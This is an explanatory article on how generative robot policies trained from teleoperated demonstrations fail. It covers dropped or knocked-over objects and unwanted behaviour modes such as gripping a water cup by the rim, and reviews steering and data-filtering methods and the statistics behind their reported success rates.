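# Runtime failures of generative robot policies trained on teleoperation demonstrations: complete task failures and misaligned behaviour modes

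## How a generative policy learns from teleoperation and runs on a robot

A robot policy is the software that turns sensor readings, usually camera images and joint positions, into the robot's next movement. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train a neural network to imitate people. To collect the training data, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. The network then learns to produce similar commands on its own. Many recent policies of this kind are generative models, related to the programs that make images from text. They sample a movement from a learned probability distribution instead of computing one fixed answer. Such policies have flipped mugs, poured sauce and folded shirts after training on a few hundred demonstrations or fewer. But when nobody is steering, they sometimes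 miss or drop the object, or finish the task in a way no user would accept.

Training networks to copy demonstrations is decades old, but the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* describe two results from 2023 as the watershed for dexterous manipulation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the diffusion version of this approach, which most later studies of failure have used. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used about ten minutes of demonstrations per task to train a pair of cheap arms to slot a battery and open a condiment cup, with 80 to 90 percent success.

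### Recording the demonstrations

Chi and colleagues published nearly every setting for one of their policies, which makes it easy to follow from training data to robot motion. The policy performs Push-T, a benchmark in which a robot with a round fingertip pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface until the block matches a marked target pose. The block and fingertip start in varying positions, and the fingertip can often go round either side of the block.

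For the real-robot version, a practised operator recorded 136 demonstrations by steering an industrial arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob pushed and twisted by hand. To vary how the demonstrations began, the operator pushed or tossed the block onto the table at random. Ten times a second, the computer stored two camera images and the position the operator commanded the arm's fingertip to move to. The images and the arm's own position make up the observation, and the commanded position is the action.

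Zhao and colleagues used a different recording setup, in which the operator moves a small "leader" arm by hand and a larger "follower" arm copies its joint angles. The system records four camera images and the joint positions 50 times a second. It stores the leader's joint positions as the action, because the follower's positions alone don't show how hard the operator was pressing. When the follower presses on something, it lags behind the leader, and the motor controller converts that gap into force.

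The teleoperation device also limits which tasks a person can demonstrate. When Chi and colleagues had an expert use two robot arms to operate a hand-cranked egg beater, the expert succeeded in all ten attempts with force feedback in the controls and failed in all ten without it.

### Behaviour cloning and the trouble with averages

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded moment as a separate exercise with a known answer. Given observation *o*, the network should output the action *a* that the person took. The simplest training objective, in the notation of Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, is plain regression:

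$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and the expectation is over the recorded pairs. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared distance between the policy's output and the demonstration.

Training a network to minimise squared error works badly when people do the same task in two ways. Suppose an obstacle stands between the gripper and its goal. From the same starting view, the gripper swings 10 centimetres left (−10) in half the demonstrations and 10 centimetres right (+10) in the other half. A network that outputs *f* has an average squared error of ½(*f* + 10)² + ½(*f* − 10)², which equals *f*² + 100. This error is smallest at *f* = 0, so the network averages two good paths and sends the gripper straight into the obstacle.

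Behaviour modes are distinct ways of doing the same task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, or lifting a cup by its handle or rim. Human demonstrations contain many modes because operators differ from one another and each operator's behaviour varies over time. A policy that represents a whole distribution over actions can in principle put half its probability on passing left, half on passing right and none on going down the middle. This was a main reason roboticists turned to generative models.

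### From noise to an action

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise. During training the computer takes a demonstrated action sequence $A^0$, picks a noise level *k* at random, adds random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of that strength, and asks the network to work out which noise it added. The network also receives the observation *O* that went with the demonstration. The loss that Chi and colleagues minimise is

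$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\varepsilon^k,\; \varepsilon_\theta(O,\, A^0 + \varepsilon^k,\, k)\big)$$

In words: the mean squared error between the noise that went in and the network's estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$ of it.

To act, the policy runs this backwards. It begins with pure random noise $A^K$ and no demonstration at all, and repeats one step until it reaches a clean action sequence $A^0$:

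$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\big)$$

The network estimates the noise in the current sequence. The computer subtracts γ times that estimate, adds a little fresh noise of size σ, and multiplies the result by α. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 16 denoising steps on the real robot to save time.

The loss is still a squared error, so the network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the noisy value it receives. This keeps the final result from landing in the middle. In the obstacle example, with clean actions at −10 and +10, suppose the noisy value is +3. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate of the clean action is about +2.9, still close to the middle. When the standard deviation is down to 3, the same +3 gives an estimate of +9.97, since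 a value that far to the right could hardly have come from the left-hand route. A value of −3 gives the same estimates with the sign reversed. The random starting noise therefore strongly influences which side the sample ends up on, and the later steps move it the rest of the way there.

Flow matching, the other common method, trains the network to predict a velocity. At any point on the straight line from random noise *z* to a demonstrated action *a*, the target velocity is *a* − *z*. To act, the policy draws *z* once and follows the predicted velocities to an action in a few steps (nine in Pan and colleagues' experiments), usually without adding fresh noise along the way.

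The evidence now weighs against the idea that generative policies work well because they keep several modes apart. Chi and colleagues reported that their Push-T policy approached the block about equally often from the left and from the right, while older methods favoured one side or failed to commit to either. Pan and colleagues later compared generative and regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression matched the generative policies on most tasks and fell clearly behind on only a handful that demand high precision. On Push-T, they also averaged 64 samples from a flow policy before acting, and the score dropped only from 0.97 to 0.95. If the samples had been split between left and right, averaging them should have lowered the score much more. Pan and colleagues attribute the success of generative policies to computing the action in several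 supervised steps, combined with noise during training. The obstacle argument is still mathematically correct, but a network that can represent both routes will not necessarily learn to do so. The policies trained for *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) mostly pushed the block one way round even though the data were balanced.

### From an action chunk to motion

The policy outputs a short sequence of actions called an action chunk. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the term from psychology, where it describes people grouping small movements into a unit. At time *t* the policy predicts *h* actions, $a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+h-1}$. The robot executes the first *m* and discards any that remain. It then reads its cameras again, and the policy predicts a new chunk.

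On the real Push-T robot, the policy predicted *h* = 16 actions at a time, and the robot executed *m* = 6 of them before the next prediction. At ten actions a second, the policy planned 1.6 seconds ahead and the robot moved for 0.6 seconds per prediction. Runs lasted 22.9 seconds on average, so a typical run used about 38 predictions. An ordinary controller filled in the motion between actions at 125 set-points a second. The robot succeeded in 95 percent of 20 trials.

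The number of actions a robot executes from each chunk is a compromise between consistency and reaction speed. If the robot sampled each action separately, one could come from the left-hand route and the next from the right-hand route. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) write in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that a policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but should not jitter between the two. Committing to a chunk suppresses the jitter. It also helps when the recordings contain pauses, from which a policy that predicts one step at a time can learn to stand still and never start again. But a robot halfway through a long chunk reacts late. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions was best for most of their tasks.

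Some robots follow a plan for much longer before updating it. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy on tasks such as picking up a cup, with 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task. The policy outputs 64 actions at a time and the arm executes 15 per second, so one chunk lasts 64 / 15 ≈ 4.3 seconds. They treat each chunk as an open-loop plan, meaning that new camera images don't affect the motion until the chunk ends. If the gripper brushes the cup after one second, the arm continues the planned motion for about three more seconds.

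### Few demonstrations, large networks, unfamiliar scenes

Diffusion policies have many parameters for the amount of data they learn from. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical one has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. In the original work, Chi and colleagues used a denoising network of 256 million parameters and an image encoder of 22 million for most simulated tasks with camera images. On the real robot, the denoising network had 67 million parameters and the encoder 22 million. The 136 Push-T demonstrations, at roughly 20 seconds each and ten samples a second, contain some 28,000 recorded moments, so the real-robot policy had more than 3,000 parameters per moment. Neighbouring moments look much alike, so the data is less varied than that count suggests. He and colleagues argue that networks this large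 relative to their data largely memorise the recorded action sequences and replay them.

The training loss measures error only on observations from the demonstrations, so it is uncertain how such a policy will act in a situation that nobody recorded. Any difference between those observations and what the robot meets later is called distribution shift. Examples include a cup further to the left than in any recording, a different tablecloth, or a hand in front of the camera. The robot can also cause the shift itself, when small errors push the arm into positions that no operator visited.

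Distribution shift does not always lead to failure. When someone waved a hand in front of the Push-T robot's camera for three seconds, the motion became slightly jittery but stayed on course. When someone moved the block during a run, the policy changed direction and pushed it back. The egg-beater policy, however, succeeded in 55 percent of 20 trials, and Chi and colleagues list starting positions outside the range of the demonstrations among the main causes of failure.

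### Two kinds of failure, two ways to count

Wu and colleagues divide the failures of generative policies into two kinds. In a complete task failure, the robot does not complete the task, for example because it knocks over the cup it is reaching for. In a misaligned behaviour mode, the robot may well complete the task, but in a way that is unsafe, unwanted or wrong for the situation. Their example is a robot that serves a guest a cup of water with its gripper in the water. This robot would pass a test that only checks whether the cup left the table.

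*Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines two rates that distinguish complete task failures from misaligned behaviour modes. Both are measured over a set of rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy. The task completion rate is the share of rollouts that finish the task in any way. The deployment success rate is the share that finish it through an acceptable behaviour mode. Whoever deploys the robot decides which modes are acceptable, so the same policy can have different deployment success rates in different kitchens.

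In an invented example of ten rollouts with the cup, two end with the cup on its side, three with the robot lifting the cup with a finger in the water, and five with the robot lifting it by the handle. The task completion rate is 8 out of 10, and the deployment success rate is 5 out of 10. The two knocked-over cups are complete task failures, and the three lifts with a finger in the water are misaligned completions, which account for the difference between the two rates. Ten rollouts is a common sample size on real hardware, but it is small enough that a measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

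Published success rates need careful reading because researchers define success differently. Chi and colleagues' 95 percent on the real Push-T task is a task completion rate, since they scored only where the block ended up. Wu and colleagues report a deployment success rate, which counts a trial as successful only if the robot completed the task and did what the user wanted.

On Push-T, a policy's task completion rate can be much higher than its deployment success rate. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that finished the simulated task in every rollout but had an average deployment success rate of 50 percent. That average is largely a result of the scoring method. They counted only "left" as an acceptable mode, then only "right", and averaged the two results, so any policy that always finishes will average about 50 percent, however strongly it favours one side. The higher of the two results,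 54 percent, is more informative because it shows that this policy split its rollouts almost evenly. Someone who needed the block pushed from one particular side would have got that in about half the runs.

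## A robot serving a cup of water: wrong grasps and knocked-over cups

The example of a robot putting its gripper in a guest's water comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues on three household tasks: picking up a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and moving a fork from the table into a bowl. They used a Franka, a robot arm common in research labs, with a 3D-printed gripper, one camera on its wrist and another in front of it. For each task, they trained a separate diffusion policy on 100 teleoperated demonstrations, deliberately recording more than one way of doing the task.

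The operator gripped the cup by its handle in half of the cup demonstrations and gripped the rim, with part of the gripper touching the inner surface, in the other half. The bag demonstrations split evenly between squeezing the middle and pinching the top edge. The fork demonstrations included 25 for each combination of grip (handle or tines) and release height over the bowl (high or low).

All of these demonstrations complete the task, but a written instruction determines which ones are acceptable. The original cup instruction is to serve the cup of water to a guest, so the robot should grip the handle. The bag instruction is to touch the bag as little as possible, to avoid crushing the chips. The fork instruction is to keep the fork clean enough to eat with. In deployment, the policies succeeded 30 percent of the time with the cup, 20 percent with the bag and 10 percent with the fork. Wu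 and colleagues describe failures that include knocked-over cups, wet grippers and crushed chips.

### The same policy under a different instruction

Wu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions. For the cup, they warned that oil covers the handle, so gripping it is unsafe and the robot should grip the rim. For the bag, they asked for a stable hold, which makes squeezing the middle the better choice. For the fork, they asked for as much contact as possible, which favours the tines. Success rates rose to 50 percent for the cup, 40 percent for the bag and 30 percent for the fork.

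The policies had not improved. They receive only the camera images and the state of the arm, so a new instruction changes which grips count as a success without affecting the grips they produce.

Wu and colleagues do not report the rate of complete task failures separately, but it can also be roughly estimated from the two cup figures. In one analysis, they sorted cup behaviour into handle grips, rim grips and failed grasps. The estimate assumes that every trial falls into exactly one of these categories, and that only handle grips are acceptable under the first instruction and only rim grips under the second. About 30 percent of trials would then be handle grips and about 50 percent rim grips, leaving about 20 percent as complete task failures. The same calculation gives 40 percent for the bag. It doesn't work for the fork, because a fork trial could be unacceptable under both instructions.

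These estimates are weak because the samples are small. The paper's text gives 20 trials per method, but there were probably only 10, judging by the error bars in its table. A success rate of 30 percent has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*), which is 0.145 for 10 trials and 0.102 for 20, and the table gives 0.14. All 30 success rates in the table are also multiples of 10 percent, whereas with 20 trials many of them should have ended in a 5. If the two cup figures come from separate batches of ten, the estimate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. The true rate of complete task failures could then easily be close to zero or around 40 percent.

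### The right grip with too little probability

According to Wu and colleagues, the policy can often produce the right grip but puts "too much probability mass on an undesired mode". For the cup, this follows almost directly from the training data. The demonstrations are split evenly between the two grips, so even a policy that imitated them perfectly would grip the rim in half its trials and score about 50 percent under either instruction. When the robot puts its gripper in the guest's water, it is therefore copying what the operator did, and adding more demonstrations in the same proportions would not remove the behaviour.

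If the right grip is available but too rare, the robot can sample several plans and execute a good one. Suppose each plan has a 30 percent chance of being good, independently of the others. The chance that six plans include at least one good one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^6 = 1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

A perfect judge choosing among six plans would therefore raise success from 30 to 88 percent without any retraining.

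This calculation assumes a 30 percent chance every time the robot looks at a cup. The measured 30 percent is an average over trials with different starting arrangements, while all six plans come from one view of one cup. If the policy always took the handle in 30 percent of arrangements and never in the rest, six samples would be no better than one. That is a real possibility, since Pan and colleagues' averaging test on Push-T suggests that samples from the same observation can be mostly alike. Sampling again helps only when both grips have some probability in the current arrangement.

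Wu and colleagues' system samples 100 plans and reduces them to six candidates, so these are not six independent draws either. In the main text, the reduction step is non-maximum suppression, which keeps one plan and discards its near-duplicates. In the appendix, it is clustering, where an algorithm sorts the 100 motions into six groups and the average motion of each group becomes a candidate. With either method, a rare grip has a better chance of becoming a candidate than it would in six independent draws. A grip with a probability of 5 percent turns up at least once in six draws about 26 percent of the time, and in 100 draws about 99 percent of the time.

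Clustering may not put the rare grip in its own group, though. If a group contains both handle grips and rim grips, its average is a motion that no operator demonstrated, and that motion may miss both the handle and the rim.

### How steering chooses a plan

Policy steering changes which actions a trained policy produces while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, steering means solving

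$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a \in \{a^1, \dots, a^K\}} \mathbb{E}\big[R(o_{\text{future}};\, \ell)\big]$$

Here $a^1, \dots, a^K$ are the candidate plans, $o_{\text{future}}$ is what the cameras would record if the robot executed plan *a*, and *R* measures how well that outcome fits the instruction $\ell$. The computer has to predict each plan's outcome and then judge it, which Wu and colleagues' system, FOREWARN, does in four steps.

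1. The policy samples 100 plans from the current observation, and the computer reduces them to six.
2. A world model, which is a network trained to predict the consequences of actions, compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers. It then updates that list once for each of the 64 actions in the plan.
3. A language model converts 16 of those 64 predicted states into a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.2, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on descriptions they had written by hand.
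4. The same language model receives the six sentences and the instruction and selects one plan, which the robot executes.

Describing plans in sentences lets the system use what a language model learned from text, for instance that oil makes a handle slippery. Raw plans are lists of gripper positions, which language models handle badly. When Wu and colleagues removed the world model and fine-tuned the language model to describe plans directly from the action numbers, 37 percent of its cup descriptions were correct, compared with 87 percent for the full system. GPT-4o, given real camera frames of the finished motion, described the cup grip correctly 61 percent of the time.

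The table gives success rates in percent for the policy alone and for three ways of choosing among its plans.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| World model and descriptions (FOREWARN) | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| World model and success classifier | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
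| Descriptions without a world model | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

If each entry in the table represents ten trials, that is too few to trust any single comparison, but the overall gain is large. Steering raised the total from 6 to 22 successes in 30 trials under the original instructions, and from 12 to 21 in 30 under the new ones. This supports the diagnosis, since steering selected plans from the policy's own samples, which must often have included an acceptable one.

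Steering with an outdated success classifier can turn an occasional misaligned mode into the robot's usual behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained the success classifier to sort predicted outcomes into successes and failures, using labels based on the original instructions. Under those instructions, it did as well as the full system. When the cup's handle was oily, it succeeded in none of its trials, while the unsteered policy succeeded in half. The classifier had learned a single definition of success and could not be given a new one, so it probably kept selecting handle grips.

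The full system handled the new instructions, but these still depended on which part of the object the robot gripped, a feature the hand-written descriptions already included. An instruction about something the descriptions leave out, such as how fast the cup moves, would be a harder test.

It is also unclear whether steering prevented knocked-over cups or only corrected the choice of grip. The policy's success rate on the cup task with steering was 80 percent, the same as the rough estimate of how often the unsteered policy picked up the cup at all. That would be consistent with steering correcting the grip without reducing complete task failures, but the samples are too small to be sure.

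### What steering costs

Wu and colleagues ran the unsteered policy another 250 times per task, two and a half times the number of demonstrations, to collect data for the world model. Someone also has to label the behaviour. The extra runs included failures, because the world model must be trained on failures such as spilling or crushing things to predict them and help the robot avoid them later.

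Each decision takes 3.7 seconds: 0.1 for the world model, 1.3 for the descriptions and 2.3 for the choice. A plan of 64 actions lasts about 4.3 seconds, so a robot that waits for every decision stands still almost half the time. Editing the policy's weights to remove the unwanted grip would avoid this delay but require further training.

Errors in the descriptions seem to matter about as much as the world model's inaccurate predictions, which Wu and colleagues blame for most of the remaining failures. When they tested the two separately on the cup and bag, the world model was right 78 percent of the time on average and the descriptions 80 percent. Replacing the predicted future with the real one raised the accuracy of the descriptions only from 82 to 85 percent, so a better world model alone would probably not fix most of the errors.

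### When a person does the steering

If the policy has the right skill but selects it too rarely, a clear signal of what the user wants should be enough to correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*. They built a toy kitchen and recorded 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. The demonstrators moved the arm by hand instead of using teleoperation. During each run, a user watched the robot begin one skill and tried to switch it to another.

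Without intervention, the robot executed its skill successfully 90 percent of the time, but the skill was the one the user wanted only 38 percent of the time. It executed the wanted skill successfully 34 percent of the time, so most of the unsatisfactory results came from misaligned behaviour modes.

Users could push the arm by hand towards the object they had in mind. The robot then attempted the right skill 89 percent of the time, but its execution success fell to 37 percent. In 59 percent of cases it attempted the right skill and failed, so the correction turned many misaligned behaviours into complete task failures. It completed the right skill in only 30 percent of cases, slightly fewer than with no intervention. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to distribution shift, since a push can leave the arm where no demonstrator had taken it.

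A gentler method lets the user click on a point in the camera image. The computer then adjusts the noise estimate at every denoising step, which in the notation used earlier for diffusion policies becomes

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \beta\, \nabla_{A^k}\, \xi(A^k, z)$$

The function ξ measures the distance between the planned motion and the clicked point *z*, and β sets the strength of the correction. Because the denoising step subtracts the noise estimate, the added term moves the plan closer to the point. Researchers call this guidance. Unlike choosing from a list, it changes the plan while the policy is generating it.

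Guidance can also push a plan away from anything the policy learned. In a simulated block-stacking task with strong guidance, the robot aimed at the intended block 86 percent of the time but executed the move successfully only 15 percent of the time. When Wang, Wang and colleagues switched the guidance off for the second half of the denoising steps, the robot still aimed at the right block 83 percent of the time, and execution success rose to 84 percent. This is consistent with the early denoising steps largely determining the route.

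In the kitchen, the robot did best when the policy repeated each denoising step several times at the same noise level before moving to the next. Repeating the steps gives the policy more chances to correct the guided plan towards motions it learned. The robot completed the wanted skill 55 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. It attempted the right skill but failed in 16 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent when nobody intervened.

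Choosing from a batch of unmodified plans had the opposite weakness. In block stacking, every execution succeeded, but the robot went for the intended block only 33 percent of the time, because the batch often contained no plan for that block. Ranking can only select from plans the policy has sampled, and some policies lose a demonstrated mode altogether in training.

### Finding rare behaviours

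Guidance can sometimes produce behaviours that are too rare to turn up in a small batch. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, replaced the user's click with photographs of outcomes the user wants and, optionally, outcomes to avoid. A dynamics model, which is a world model used here to predict one later state, takes the current image and the partly denoised action. It predicts features $\hat z$ of the image that will follow. The score that steers the denoising is

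$$d = \log \sum_i e^{-\lVert \phi(g_i^+) - \hat z \rVert^2 / \sigma} \;-\; \log \sum_j e^{-\lVert \phi(g_j^-) - \hat z \rVert^2 / \sigma}$$

Here $g_i^+$ are the wanted pictures, $g_j^-$ are the unwanted ones, φ turns a picture into features, and σ controls how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The score is high when the predicted outcome closely resembles at least one wanted picture and no unwanted picture. Du and Song got better results with the plain distance than with its square.

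The researchers compared guidance with picking the best of five samples, using the same dynamics model for both. Their main tests used a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured cubes. For the fixed parts of the desk, guidance produced the requested behaviour 70 percent of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. For the cubes, whose positions changed between trials, picking from five samples did no better than the unsteered policy.

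Du and Song then trained the policy after removing most of the demonstrations of turning the switch on. With only 1 percent of them left, guidance still got the robot to turn on the switch in 40 percent of trials, and it consistently beat sampling when such data were scarce. Sampling does worse partly because a behaviour with a probability of 1 percent appears in five independent samples only about 5 percent of the time. Du and Song also point out that when the gripper is already close to an object, all the samples may involve that object, in which case choosing among them cannot make the robot leave it alone.

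Researchers used a real robot arm to test steering on a publicly available policy that picks up a cup and places it on a saucer. Without steering, the robot chose at random between two cups of different colours. With steering, it took the requested colour in 72.5 percent of trials. When a grey cup hid the requested red one, the robot found the red cup in 80 percent of trials.

The policy may not have learned everything these successes required, because guidance also brings knowledge from the dynamics model into the plan. That model had its own training data, which in some experiments was far more varied than the policy's. In one test, Du and Song steered the cup policy towards a computer mouse, which it had never learned to handle. The robot touched the mouse twice as often as before, although it still went for the mug more often. Unlike ranking unmodified plans, guidance can therefore improve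 results by adding behaviour the policy hadn't learned.

Du and Song's method is also poorly suited to serving water in its current form. They acknowledge that pictures of outcomes make it hard to specify how the robot should reach those outcomes. A photograph of a cup in front of a guest looks much the same whether the robot carried the cup by its handle or with a finger in the water.

### Obstacles and moved objects

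Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, offer a stronger version of the diagnosis that covers complete task failures in changed surroundings as well as unwanted grips. They argue that when a policy fails near an obstacle, on a shifted surface or in mild clutter, the failure "rarely reflect[s] missing motor skills". In their view, the policy has learned the necessary movements but ties them too closely to the layouts seen in training. If they are right, steering should correct many of these failures without new demonstrations.

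The Vision-Language Steering method uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to write a scoring program for each stage of the task. Other software first marks 3D points on the relevant objects. The program might then score a plan by how close it brings the gripper to a cup handle. During denoising, the method calculates which small changes to the plan would raise its score and applies them. It also denoises a batch of plans together, copying high-scoring plans and dropping low-scoring ones.

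On the simulated desk that Du and Song also used, steering raised the success rate to 94 percent for the cubes and 87 percent for the fixed parts. The unsteered rates were only about 13 and 9 percent, judging by the improvement factors that Liu and colleagues give. Those low rates are weak evidence about failure in changed surroundings, because a policy that can do many things at the desk, and gets no information about which one the user wants, will usually do something else. The result mainly shows that steering can select a requested behaviour.

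LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves objects or changes the instruction after training, more directly tests the claim that missing skills are rarely to blame for failures. Liu and colleagues steered a version of π0.5, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and written instructions, and its average success rate rose from 23.7 to 36.8 percent. Nearly two thirds of the trials still failed. With moved objects, success rose from 16 to 45 percent in one group of tasks but only from 41 to 42 percent in another. The remaining failures could come from missing skills, bad scoring programs or guidance that pushed the plan too far, and the success rates alone cannot separate these causes. The results show that some failures in rearranged scenes are recoverable, but not that missing skills are rarely to blame. The tests also change object positions and instructions rather than blocking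 the robot's path, so they provide little evidence about obstacles.

Tests on a real Franka arm gave similarly mixed results. In familiar arrangements, steering raised the average score from about 50 to 69 percent. When the researchers replaced a banana with a mug that the policy had never seen, steering raised the score from 0 to 40 percent over 20 trials. The robot earned half marks for gripping the right object even if it then failed to place it, so the score may overstate how often it finished the task. Still, the policy evidently had some movements that steering could redirect towards the mug.

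Liu and colleagues list computing time as a limitation because their method processes many plans at once and may repeat denoising steps. Researchers are still working on speed, for example in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026), which is about policies that generate an action in a single step.

### When every candidate is bad

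A robot that must choose one of six plans will execute a bad plan if all six are bad. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation of FOREWARN. In a later study, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that a language model judging the plans may select a faulty one instead of rejecting them all. It can also select a plan with high confidence when the instruction is ambiguous, such as when the user hasn't said which of two holes a block should go into.

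The system adds a "none of the above" option to the list and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide how many options to keep. To calibrate it, a person marks every acceptable option at each decision in a set of task runs. For each run, the computer records the lowest probability the judge gave any acceptable option. Suppose the user tolerates an error rate of 10 percent, and in 90 percent of the calibration runs that lowest probability was at least 0.15. The robot will then keep roughly every option with a probability of 0.15 or more.

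If one plan remains, the robot executes it. If several remain, it asks the user a question, such as whether the block should go on the left or right. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and the corrections become training data for the policy. Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement over uncalibrated steering in ambiguous situations.

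This approach drops the assumption that a good plan is always available, but it needs a person present to answer questions and take control. The statistical guarantee also applies only when the robot's new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A robot calibrated on one set of cups has no such guarantee in a kitchen with different cups, lighting and requests.

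## A knife handed over blade-first: unwanted behaviour learned from mixed demonstrations

A robot can hand a person a knife handle-first or blade-first, and both handovers complete the task. Wang and colleagues used this case to study how policies acquire misaligned behaviour modes and how to remove them. They recorded 40 teleoperated handovers of each kind and trained a policy on the mixture. The policy learned to hand over the knife both ways, much as the water-serving policy learned both grips its operators had demonstrated.

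Wang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of demonstration on purpose. Outside such experiments, mixtures arise because large robot datasets pool recordings from many operators, places and setups. An operator passing a knife to a clamp has no reason to turn the blade away, and the recording is still a good demonstration of moving a knife. The experiment tests what a policy does after learning from dangerous versions of a task, not how often shared datasets contain them.

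### Why imitation does not favour the handle

Suppose a share *q* of the demonstrations are handle-first, all starting from the same view, and the policy hands over the knife handle-first with probability *p*. Training that maximises the likelihood of the recorded behaviour then maximises

$$q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This expression is largest at *p* = *q*, so a perfect imitator matches any split in the data, not only an even one like that of the cup demonstrations. If one demonstration in ten is blade-first, the imitator hands over the knife blade-first one time in ten. The diffusion and flow-matching losses have different forms, but a perfect fit to either would reproduce the same proportions, although real networks can deviate from them.

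No term in the expression depends on which handover is safe. Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Behavior Transformers* that human demonstrations usually come without scores that could separate good versions from bad ones. They counted their method's ability to capture the major modes in a dataset as a strength. Trained on the knife recordings, such a method would learn to present the blade.

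Some roboticists used to avoid mixed data. For *Grasping with Chopsticks* (2020), a single expert recorded all 500 demonstrations for each object, because varied behaviour might interfere with standard behaviour cloning. One person's habits are easier to check than a hundred people's, but one person can't record a very large dataset.

### Eight tasks and what their averages hide

Wang and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation and four on a Franka arm. Three of the simulated tasks involve pushing: Push-T (96 demonstrations), Push-Wall (60) and Push-Pillars (120). In the fourth, a four-legged robot walks to its goal, using a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. Push-Pillars has four routes, while the other three simulated tasks can each be done on the left or the right.

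The real robot arm placed a knife in one of two locations, placed a bottle in one of three, moved a block past either side of an obstacle, and handed over a knife. Each mode had 40 demonstrations. The handover policy was a fine-tuned version of π0.5, the pretrained policy that Liu and colleagues steered. The other real-robot policies were diffusion policies.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues compared three policies per task: the original, trained on all the demonstrations; one trained from scratch on demonstrations of the wanted mode only; and one made by editing the original's weights. They treated each mode in turn as the only acceptable one and averaged the results. The table gives the average deployment success rate, followed by the task completion rate, in percent.

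| Task | Original | Retrained on filtered data | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 50.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.3 / 98.7 |
| Push-Wall | 37.0 / 74.0 | 78.0 / 78.0 | 80.7 / 80.7 |
| Push-Pillars | 21.5 / 86.0 | 72.5 / 75.0 | 72.3 / 80.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 50.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 84.3 / 84.7 |

As on Push-T, the averaging fixes the original policies' success rates, because every completed run counts as a success for exactly one target. If *C* is the completion rate, *K* the number of modes and $s_k$ the success rate when mode *k* is the target, then

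$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k = \frac{C}{K}$$

For Push-Wall this gives 74 / 2 = 37, and for Push-Pillars 86 / 4 = 21.5.

The success rate for a policy's best target shows more clearly how the policy divided its runs between modes. On Push-Wall that rate was 38 percent, which leaves 36 percent for the other side, a nearly even split. The four-legged robot's split was also close to even, at 56 and 44 percent. On Push-Pillars, however, the robot took one route in 54 percent of all runs and the other three in only 32 percent combined. Someone who needed one of those three would have got it about 11 percent of the time on average, half of what the published average suggests.

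The bottle policy was even more lopsided. Wang and colleagues tested it with two pairs of acceptable locations, left or right and middle or right. The original policy completed 95 percent of its runs, and its success rates for the two pairs averaged 50 percent, so they add up to 100 percent. That sum counts the right-hand location twice and the others once, so the robot chose the right in only about 5 percent of runs, although a third of the demonstrations had shown that location. This assumes that both success rates come from the same or similar runs.

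### Taking the unwanted demonstrations out

Retraining on filtered data is the most direct test of whether mixed demonstrations cause the unwanted behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept the learning method and removed the demonstrations of the unwanted modes. The retrained policies never completed three of the simulated tasks in an unwanted mode, and did so in only 2.5 percent of runs in Push-Pillars.

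Filtering also worked for π0.5, which had already been trained on a lot of other robot data before this fine-tuning. On Push-Wall, the retrained version completed 82 percent of its runs, all on the requested side. On Push-Pillars, it took an unwanted route in only 2 percent of runs. In these tasks, the fine-tuning demonstrations determined the route, and earlier training did not bring the unwanted routes back.

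Retraining requires the original recordings and a new training run each time the target changes. It can also discard useful data, because demonstrations of different routes have much in common. Push-Pillars completion fell from 86 to 75 percent when each policy learned from one route alone.

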